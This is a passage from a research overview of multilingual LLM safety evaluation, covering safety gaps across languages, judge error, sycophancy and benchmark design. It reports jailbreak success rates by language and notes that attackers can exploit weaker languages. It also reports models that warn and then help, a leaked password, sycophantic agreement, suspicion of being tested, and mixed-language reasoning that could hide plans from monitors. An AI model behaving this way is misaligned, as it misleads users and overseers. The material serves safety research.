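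People who also read a larger language can get around this by asking in their own language and reading the answer in the larger one, but people who speak only the smaller language can't, and they may need the service most. Some of these languages have many speakers. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), a developer working in Ethiopia said that most models supported Amharic to some extent but didn't support Oromo at all. Oromo has tens of millions of speakers, including most of the farmers in the region where the Ethiopian FarmerChat trial takes place.

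## Do models behave as safely outside English?

Most models behave less safely in other languages than in English, but estimates of the difference range from about one percentage point to more than thirty. To measure it, researchers give a model the same prompts in two languages and compare how often it answers acceptably, for instance by declining to help with a crime:

safety gap = acceptable answers in English (%) − acceptable answers in the other language (%)

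If a model answers acceptably 90% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Korean, the gap is only ten percentage points, but Korean speakers get unacceptable answers twice as often.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and found that models were typically safer in English. The studies most often covered toxicity, which includes insults, racism and sexism, and many also covered discrimination and stereotypes. Small models fine-tuned for one language were often safer in it than larger multilingual models. The reviewers didn't calculate an average safety gap between English and other languages, and one would mean little because the studies define harm so differently.

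Results on toxicity and bias are especially hard to compare between languages. Many studies rely on automatic scorers, and one of the best known, PerspectiveAPI, gives significantly different toxicity scores depending on the language. A model may therefore seem more toxic in German than in English only because the scorer gives German text higher scores. Human annotators don't fully solve this problem, because people from different cultures disagree about what is harmful, particularly in politics and religion.

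### A test by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led test run jointly by government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union. People reviewed the answers in all ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

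The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which try to make a model break its rules, such as by revealing a password it should keep secret. Another 148 concerned private information, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts by human and machine translation, and native speakers checked them. Some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, got only part of the set. An LLM judge graded the answers, then speakers of each language reviewed them. When the two disagreed, the institutes used the human grade.

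The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, open models from 2024. A first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), came out in February, but the full results didn't appear until January 2026. By then, both models were well behind the leading ones.

Vij and colleagues call the models A and B without revealing which is which. On average, Model A gave acceptable answers to 85.1% of prompts and Model B to 73.7%. Model A scored above 80% in every language, and Model B above 60%. For both models, results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The two averages differed by 11.4 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. In Swahili, the models differed by up to 31 points on a single type of harm.

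Having a lot of training text didn't guarantee results as good as in English, since Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind it too. The national teams reported these comparisons with English:

| Language | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French | All types | Average gap of about 1 point in both models |
| Cantonese | Private information, intellectual property | No significant gap |
| Farsi | Private information, intellectual property, non-violent crime | In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one wasn't |
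| Korean | Jailbreaking | 98 attempts succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Japanese | Jailbreaking | 63.7% of attempts succeeded in one model (26.3% in English) and 33% in the other (23% in English) |

The Cantonese and Farsi results look reassuring partly because those tests had no jailbreaking prompts. The models were weakest against jailbreaking in every language, especially outside English. They did best on intellectual property in most languages.

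The small average difference between French and English combines larger differences in opposite directions. Both models did 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking but 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of questions about private information. On privacy overall, English scored lower than other languages, about 8 points below the best language in Model A and 14 points below it in Model B. In English, the models often began with a warning about privacy, then helped anyway.

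These differences seem mostly real. When the verdict on a prompt differed between English and another language, the answers differed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, reviewers judged similar answers differently. However, the reported results come from a single run per language, though three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave consistent results. Many languages also had only one or two reviewers.

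### Warnings, wrong languages and nonsense

The pattern of warning first and then helping appeared in many languages, including Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. In a French example, a user asked how to take the security tag off a shirt without setting off the alarm. The model replied that this was illegal without the shop's permission, then suggested several ways to do it in case the user had bought the shirt second-hand. In some Malay answers, the model first said it couldn't help, then gave the information the user had asked for.

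The models also often answered in the wrong language. The table shows how often one of the two answered in English when prompted in another language.

| Language of the prompt | Answers in English |
|---|---|
| Telugu | over 75% |
| Japanese (excluding jailbreaking and one small set) | 62% |
| Cantonese | 50% |
| Farsi | 35% |

The same model answered another 42% of the Cantonese prompts in Mandarin and mixed the two languages in 7%, so it almost never answered entirely in Cantonese. Other answers mixed languages or scripts. For example, some replies to Telugu prompts contained Devanagari, Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

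If a model understands a Telugu prompt but answers in English, the small gaps reflect whether it recognises a harmful request in Telugu, not whether it writes safe Telugu. A newer model that answers in Telugu could be more useful but less safe, because it would have more opportunity to give harmful advice that the user could read.

Some answers were safe only because the model did not understand the question. When asked in Telugu about the parents of a private individual, one model produced an incomprehensible story about a film star. Many of the Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were unrelated to the prompt. A better model would understand more of the harmful requests, so avoiding harmful answers would depend more on its safety training.

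Farsi answers were often less firm than English ones, even when both were acceptable. A model asked about denying girls an education strongly condemned the idea in English but said in Farsi only that girls could benefit from education. Reviewers also noticed less direct refusals in French, Korean and Japanese. Some of this difference may be politeness, which a good model should adapt to the language. But one Farsi answer gave advice that would be worse than the English advice in any culture. When a user asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised reporting it to the authorities and avoiding direct contact, while the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour.

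A model's output is harder for people to check when it mixes languages. A reviewer who knows Telugu and English may not be able to read a sentence in Chinese, and translating it separately can lose its connection to the rest of the answer. The same problem could affect the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer, which developers read for signs of bad behaviour. Someone who reads only English could miss a plan that the model wrote partly in Chinese. The two models in this exercise didn't write separate reasoning, so the exercise provides no direct evidence of how often that would happen.

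### What the automatic judge missed

The LLM judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. The rate was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It was at most 5% in the other four languages, including English.

A low rate of disagreement can still hide many missed harms, because most answers are acceptable and therefore easy to agree on. The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime:

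| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable to people but not to the judge | 0 | 0 |

The judge rated 90% of the first model's answers acceptable, while the human reviewers rated 80% acceptable. They disagreed about only 10% of the answers, but the judge missed half of the unacceptable ones. For the second model, it missed nearly two-thirds. The true disagreement may be larger, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdict before they gave their own.

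The judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer because it began with a warning. It also took some refusals too literally. In one French test, a model refused to reveal the password but told the user that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge scored this as keeping the secret.

Because the judge agreed with people more often in English than in Japanese or Telugu, using it alone could make the safety gap look smaller than it is. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had already seen signs of this in 2025, when the automatic results looked fairly similar across languages until speakers reviewed the answers and found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

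### Agreeing with a dangerous idea

A model can also do harm through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A sycophantic model might encourage a bad idea, such as by telling someone who feels fine after several drinks that it is safe to drive home.

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. Their prompts covered 33 topics, from entertainment to immigration, drug use and crime. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that agreed with the user and one that politely disagreed or declined. They machine-translated the prompts and answers, and two volunteers per language checked the translations.

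The researchers scored prepared answers instead of having the models write their own. Each answer's score was the average log probability that the model gave its tokens after the prompt. Averaging prevents a longer answer from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. If the agreeing answer scored higher, the researchers counted the model as sycophantic on that prompt. They made 188,100 such comparisons for each model, or about 1.1 million in total.

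The table shows how often each model preferred to agree in three groups of languages. The first group has 19 high-resource languages, such as Spanish and Chinese. The second has 14 languages with less text, such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The third has five languages that are almost absent from the usual post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

| Model | High-resource | Less text | Almost absent |
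|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models preferred the agreeing answer more often in the third group than in the first. The results for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, depended heavily on the languages tested. It did slightly better in the second group, which includes the Indian languages its developers trained it for, than in the high-resource languages, but its rate nearly tripled in the third group.

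However, a model that couldn't tell the two answers apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time. The averages in the third group are between 35% and 57%, so they may reflect poor comprehension more than a tendency to agree. Shah and colleagues found that the increase was about the same whatever the topic. In Qwen 2.5, for example, it was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones. They conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages. But the increase would also be similar across topics if the model read Khmer badly.

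Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the worst results. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred to agree on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. Some of this could come from the scoring method. When a tokenizer cuts a word into single bytes, many of the tokens are easy to predict regardless of the answer's content, so small differences in wording might repeatedly favour the same kind of answer. Either way, a model isn't safe to rely on in Khmer if it can't tell good advice from dangerous agreement in that language.

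The researchers blame training coverage and inefficient tokenizers, not model size. The coverage explanation fits the Sarvam-M results well, but the evidence against size is weak because all six models are fairly small and differ in many other ways. The tokenizer's effect is again hard to separate from that of scarce training text.

Much more capable models also respond differently in different languages. In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of the values its Claude models express. The Decoder reports that Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, with more humour and affirmation. In English and Russian, it was more likely to question assumptions and correct details. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* gives an example in which Claude framed its assessment of the same business plan differently for someone asking in Hindi and someone asking in Russian.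 *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Claude tended to do what the user asked in Indonesian without mentioning its own uncertainty.

A person who asks about a plan in Hindi may be less likely to hear about a serious flaw than one who asks in Russian. A warm answer isn't necessarily sycophantic, though, and many Hindi speakers may find a Russian-style answer rude.

### Results for newer models

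Developers publish some safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It gives only a combined result for all seven languages.

A rate of harmful answers combined across languages still limits how large the gap between languages can be. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the harmful answers were in one language, that language's rate would be seven times the average. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

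| Model | Harmful answers through the API | Harmful answers on Claude.ai | Upper limit for one language on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

For Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai, then, the gap between English and any of the other six languages can be no more than about three percentage points on these prompts. For the API, which other companies use to build their own services, the gap could be as large as 37 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be close to that. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly showed only minimal differences between the same seven languages.

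The two sets of results differ because Claude.ai adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The API tests had no system prompt. An organisation that uses the API for a health service in Hindi would have to write its own instructions, and Anthropic encourages developers to include safeguards in them. Both sets of tests left out some protections that Anthropic uses in practice, such as real-time monitoring.

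Through the API, Fable 5.1 did worse than the older models, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, much as the two models in the government test did. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many discouraged drug use. On child safety, 0.1% of the answers through the API were harmful, so by the same calculation no language could have had a rate above 0.7%.

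Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in any of the seven languages through the API, and 0.34% of them on Claude.ai. It therefore didn't keep its harmful answers rare by refusing every sensitive question outside English.

These results are encouraging for speakers of the seven languages, but all seven have a lot of text online. The test included no Swahili, Telugu or Khmer. Anthropic also ran longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually pushed the model towards harm, but it doesn't list their languages. The model did worse in those conversations. Through the API, it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the child-safety conversations, compared with 100% on Claude.ai.

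Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The same presumably applies in every language.

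### Why the estimates range from slight to large

Much of the variation between results comes from which languages are tested. The government test found a gap of about one point for French, which makes up a few percent of the web. In *Position*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues cite a rise in harmful answers from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. A study that averages over French, German and Spanish will therefore tend to find a small gap, while one that includes Igbo may find a very large one. But knowing that a language is "low-resource" isn't enough to predict the result, since Sarvam-M scores well in its target languages.

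Safety also depends on the type of harm, even for the same model and language. In the government test, French speakers got safer answers than English speakers to some privacy questions but less safe answers to jailbreaking attempts. People who want harmful answers can choose a language with weaker safeguards, so a small average gap on ordinary requests may understate the risk.

Newer models probably have smaller gaps in well-supported languages, if only because they give fewer harmful answers overall. Model B in the government test answered 26% of prompts unacceptably, which left much more room for differences between languages than there is in a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts across seven languages. But the two tests used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to better models. Newer versions can also be less safe, as Fable 5.1 was through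 the API. And many people will keep using older or smaller open models, which can run on cheap hardware without a reliable internet connection. Those models may be the only practical choice for some speakers of the languages in which they are least safe.

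## Do multilingual safety tests measure the right thing?

Most safety research tests only English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology. They found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and discarded the 28% that weren't about the safety of language models. The first two columns of numbers give their counts for the rest.

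| Year | English only | Other languages | Share on English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Over the five years, 169 of 218 papers (78%) covered only English. Yong and colleagues call this a growing gap. It grew in absolute numbers, from 5 papers to 83, but English's share didn't rise. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

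The search would have missed papers on hate speech or toxicity that don't use the word "safety". *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also criticises this review and other earlier ones for not following a formal review method and for treating African languages as part of one generic low-resource group.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined the tests themselves. They reviewed 37 benchmarks, or standard sets of test items, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general ability. They scored each one from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, two of which apply only to safety. These are the averages for the safety benchmarks:

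| Dimension | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports results for each language | 1.44 |
| Deals with the shortage of text | 1.33 |
| Uses material written in the language | 1.07 |
| Adapts the content to the local culture | 0.96 |
| Measures refusals of harmless requests | 0.93 |
| Uses local categories of harm | 0.81 |
| Involves speakers of the language | 0.78 |
| Tests realistic conditions of use | 0.78 |
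| Covers dialects and mixed languages | 0.44 |

Native speakers wrote all the material for only 8 of the 37 benchmarks. Most of the others combine native, translated and AI-generated text. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks do. The individual scores are rough. A second rater scored 12 of the benchmarks and matched the first rater's scores only 51% of the time. The two agreed least on realistic conditions, native material and dialects. Mustafa and Wu then clarified the definitions and revised some scores.

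### When translation changes the request

MultiJail, a widely used safety test, consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. Of these 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems. In one, a request to "hot-wire a car", or start it without the key, had become "warm a car". In another, drugging someone's drink had become stealing it.

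Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, yet the models appeared unusually unsafe on these prompts, perhaps because the judge checked for a refusal.

To find such prompts, Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations (models at various settings) and fitted this formula:

log-odds of a safe answer = α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in the language being tested. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the overall difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A high τ means that a prompt is unusually difficult in one language, after allowing for the other terms.

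Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so mistranslation is probably not a major cause of safety gaps. But it can distort the results for individual prompts. Six of the prompts with the most extreme τ were severely mistranslated, compared with about two expected by chance.

Even a perfect translation can change how a request sounds. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ. Five of the 12 sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. The English prompts had faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 14% of them harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

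### Harms that an English test leaves out

Translating an English safety test can't add harms that the original left out. Mustafa and Wu point to IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories missing from the usual Western lists of harms, such as regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for an Asian person who has supposedly adopted Western values. Someone writing an English toxicity test would have no reason to include it.

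Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested how much local content matters. They had people translate 100 harmful prompts from an existing English benchmark into seven African languages. They also had native speakers adapt the English prompts to African settings, for example by changing a request about cheating in exams to refer to Ugandan exams, and then translated those. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with the African columns averaged over the seven languages:

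| Model | Original, English | Original, African languages | Adapted, English | Adapted, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that translated tests underestimate the risk in real use, and the higher rates of harmful answers on the adapted prompts support this. But those prompts also produced many more harmful answers in English, so the safety gap shrank from 12 points to 5 for GPT-4o and from 19 to 8 for DeepSeek. Part of the problem is therefore the unfamiliar content, not the language. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse the original English prompts, which are well known, and that would make English look safer than it is.

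Other benchmarks also suggest that testing with local material reveals more failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English, translated and culturally localised prompts and found that the localised ones exposed failures that the translated ones missed. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), Shukla, Sharma and colleagues found that some types of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear.

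### Is a confused answer a safe one?

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help much with it. Researchers still have to classify its answer, and how they do so can determine the test's result. Akinode and colleagues used three labels: harmful, refused and "deflected", for an answer that neither helps nor refuses. The table shows percentages of all the harmful prompts, for English and for the average of six African languages.

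| Model | Harmful: English / African | Refused: English / African | Deflected: English / African |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 / 38.1 | 56.3 / 17.8 | 3.8 / 44.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 81.0 / 43.4 | 5.0 / 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 / 2.4 | 76.0 / 53.6 | 21.9 / 44.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 / 9.3 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 3.5 / 7.6 |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 / 17.2 | 78.1 / 62.7 | 6.1 / 20.1 |

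GPT-3.5 is slightly safer in African languages than in English if deflected answers count as safe, but 38.5 points less safe if they count as unsafe. For the average model, the gap is 1.4 points when deflected answers count as safe and 15.4 points when they don't.

Counting confusion as safe can also make a more capable model look less safe. On African-written prompts in Amharic, Grok 4.3 gave harmful answers 18% of the time, up from 13% for Grok 3, while the share of deflected answers fell from 50% to 27%. Grok 4.3 apparently understood more of the requests and helped with some of them. But models also deflect requests they understand. Gemini deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it surely understood, perhaps to steer users towards something harmless.

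Confusion seems to be rare for some models and languages. Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of answers from xAI's Grok models, including answers in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. They also found that 22 of the 61 model configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. People checked 300 pairs of answers and confirmed that the models had complied in English and refused in the smaller language. Poor comprehension therefore can't explain every case where English looks less safe.

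Shah and colleagues used prepared answers in their sycophancy test, partly to avoid mistaking bad grammar for bad behaviour. This solves that problem, but the test doesn't measure the answers a user would receive.

A model can also look safe because it refuses too much. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark in which Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but refused more harmless requests. They also describe a filter that blocks text a model scores as statistically unusual. It blocked 87% of harmless Bengali queries. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured this kind of error.

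### When the judge is the weak link

LLM judges now do much of the grading. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 55% of the studies they reviewed used one, while only 9% relied entirely on people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) looked at 33 papers that used LLM judges on various tasks. In 23 of them, researchers had compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team, for instance, built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such check.

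Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label 1,500 answers in total. GPT-4.1, their main judge, agreed with the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. When it graded answers from GPT-5.2, a newer and stronger model, agreement in Amharic was 50%, so the rates of harmful answers they report also have a large margin of error. Newer judges did only slightly better. In Amharic, Gemini 3.5 reached 63% and Claude Opus 5 reached 60%.

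Agreement was much higher for Zhang and colleagues, whose judge matched human graders on 93–97% of answers. The judge scored answers on a six-point scale, but this figure counts only agreement on whether an answer was safe, which is easier than agreeing on one of three labels. But native speakers graded only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and other graders read the rest through Google Translate.

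A judge that makes different mistakes in different languages can create a safety gap that doesn't exist. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

measured rate = s·u + f·(1 − u)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in English and in each of two other languages, with these invented error rates:

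| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of unsafe answers caught (s) | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of acceptable answers flagged (f) | 2% | 12% | 1% |
| Unsafe answers caught | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 18 | 108 | 8 |
| Total reported as unsafe | 108 | 188 | 108 |

The test shows an 8-point gap between English and language A, although the model is equally safe in both. It shows no gap between English and language B, although the model is unsafe twice as often in language B. The language B case is realistic, since the judge in the government test missed half of one model's unacceptable answers in Japanese.

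The overall rate of agreement between the judge and people wouldn't reveal the difference. The judge agrees with people on 87% of answers in language A and 89% in language B, although its errors push the results in opposite directions. Researchers therefore need to report s and f separately.

With both numbers, they can correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers to estimate the judge's errors, then calculating:

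true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For language B, this gives (0.108 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.01), or 20%, which is correct. With the English error rates, it would give 10%, which would hide the real gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using one shared set of error rates, especially when s and f are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any mistake.

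The sample also has to be large enough. If people checked 100 unsafe answers in language B, the estimate of s could easily be off by 10 points, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 17% to 25%. To find 100 unsafe answers by random sampling, they would need to read about 500 answers.

Some researchers avoid grading answers in other languages directly. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) machine-translated the models' answers back into English before grading them. This lets the judge work in its best language, but translation errors replace some of the judge's errors, and a fluent translation could hide that the original was nonsense.

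### What an average can hide

Yong and colleagues use published harmlessness scores (100 is best) for ten languages to show that averages can mislead. The models are from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

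ChatGPT is the safest on average across languages, but PaLM 2 is the safest when each model is judged by its worst language. A developer who saw only Vicuna's average might offer it to Bengali speakers, for whom it was by far the least safe.

Guard classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, can vary even more between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of one classifier, WildGuard, on languages used in Singapore. On a scale where 100 means perfect detection, it scored 79 on Singlish, an English-based creole, and 2 on Tamil. WildGuard's developers had tested it only in English, so the result doesn't mean they built it badly. But a website that relied on it would have had almost no protection in Tamil.

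The lowest score across languages can also mislead. It may come from a language that the developer never claimed to support, and when a test covers many languages with few prompts in each, the model will probably score badly in at least one by chance. Publishing the score for every language avoids both problems and takes almost no extra work.

### Better tests and what they cost

In its July 2026 brief on multilingual testing, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on machine-translated English benchmarks. It recommends having native speakers write tests from scratch, with help from people who know the subject. The brief concerns weapons and hacking, where the test should measure how much a model adds to what someone could find without it. The baseline has to be a web search in the same language, because some knowledge is easier to find in one language than in another.

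The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A chat service may add instructions and classifiers to the model, and a failure in Hindi could come from any of them. If the model refuses properly but a classifier can't read Hindi, retraining the model won't fix the problem. Testing only the product could also miss weaknesses in the model. Claude Fable 5.1's results suggest this, because they were very different with and without Anthropic's system prompt.

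Nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so the brief proposes three tiers. Developers would fully test a set of priority languages, chosen by criteria such as number of speakers, variety of scripts and the presence of dangerous groups. A second set would get basic tests, and low-resource languages would get a minimum standard of safety and some research funding. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, but the languages where models are often least safe would get the least testing. The Forum partly recognises this and wants wider coverage for tests of deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose any language.

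It also advises developers to check their judges separately in each language and not to publish only a combined score. Two months later, Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, nevertheless gave only a combined result for seven languages in its Fable 5.1 system card.

Native-written tests take a lot of labor and money. More than 20 institutions helped build AfriHate, which has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, according to Mustafa and Wu. RTP-LX covers 28 languages, and its developers paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to rewrite prompts for each culture. By contrast, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that used machine translation and a small guard classifier to run 100 prompts in six languages on a personal computer in about two hours. But its researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the result comes from translation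 errors, classifier errors or the model itself.

A test written by native speakers can still be flawed. About two-thirds of the 110 people who wrote prompts for AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt. Scores on such tests are also hard to compare between languages. In one set of hate speech tests, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a small language of India, than in English, partly because the Bodo items were easier.

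Translated tests are better for comparison because every language gets the same items. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) uses this approach for 11 languages and adds automatic checks to catch and repair bad translations. In another project that Mustafa and Wu describe, a translation process that included human editing cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

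Which test is worth paying for depends on what a developer wants to know. A well-checked translation is more useful for measuring the safety gap between English and Bengali than two unrelated sets of native prompts. To find out whether a model is safe for people in Bangladesh, the developer also needs prompts from people who live there. Akinode and colleagues' method of adapting prompts in English before translating them is a good compromise, since it includes local content and still allows comparison between languages.

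Either kind of test needs human graders, but hiring them doesn't have to cost much. If three people each spent two minutes on every one of 500 answers, the work would take 50 hours. At the rates RTP-LX paid, that would cost about $950 to $2,700 per language, which is very little for a company that sells a model worldwide. For the smallest languages, the harder problem may be finding three qualified graders.

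## Why does safety training carry over only in part?

The usual explanation for the safety gap is that pretraining gives a model some ability in many languages, but safety training covers only a few of them. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in one of the other languages and still not refuse it.

The first two steps are well supported. Even Apertus, which covers unusually many languages, used far fewer of them in post-training than in pretraining. But models understand small languages less well than large ones, so they may sometimes fail to refuse a harmful request because they didn't understand it.

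The third step is less certain because models represent many concepts in similar ways across languages. If "harmful request" is one of those concepts, a refusal learned in English should also work in Swahili. Sometimes it does, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why refusals often fail to carry over.

### Four possible causes

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, blames uneven pretraining, too little preference data from native speakers, poor transfer of what models learn about safety, and tests that ignore local culture. These correspond roughly to four explanations, which predict different things:

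| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model understands the language poorly | Harmful and harmless requests look alike inside the model, and many answers are irrelevant |
| The model recognises harm, but this rarely triggers a refusal | The two kinds of request look different inside the model, but it helps with both. Strengthening the signal restores refusals |
| There is too little safety training in the language | Adding some closes the gap |
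| The wording is specific to a culture | The gap is concentrated in certain requests, especially those that local people wrote |

Several of these causes can be present at once. For instance, a model that only partly understands a request may also produce only a weak signal that the request is harmful. Evidence for one cause therefore rarely rules out the others.

### Does more safety data close the gap?

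Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, began by measuring the gap in GPT-4. They machine-translated harmful English prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, translated the answers back, and had GPT-4 sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant ones. They then calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

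following rate = 1 − irrelevant answers / all answers

In the high-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged less than 1% and the following rate was almost 100%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and the following rate ranged from 65% to 82%. Shen and colleagues call these problems the harmfulness curse and the relevance curse. They report headline figures of 35% harmful and 80% following for low-resource languages, but their results for individual languages average 30% and 74%. The harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, so about 22% of all the prompts in these languages got a harmful answer.

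They then tested whether safety training in more languages would help. They translated English safety data into five high-resource and five low-resource languages and trained Llama 2 7B on it. The table shows the harmful rate after each kind of training, with Meta's chat version of the model for comparison.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
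| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
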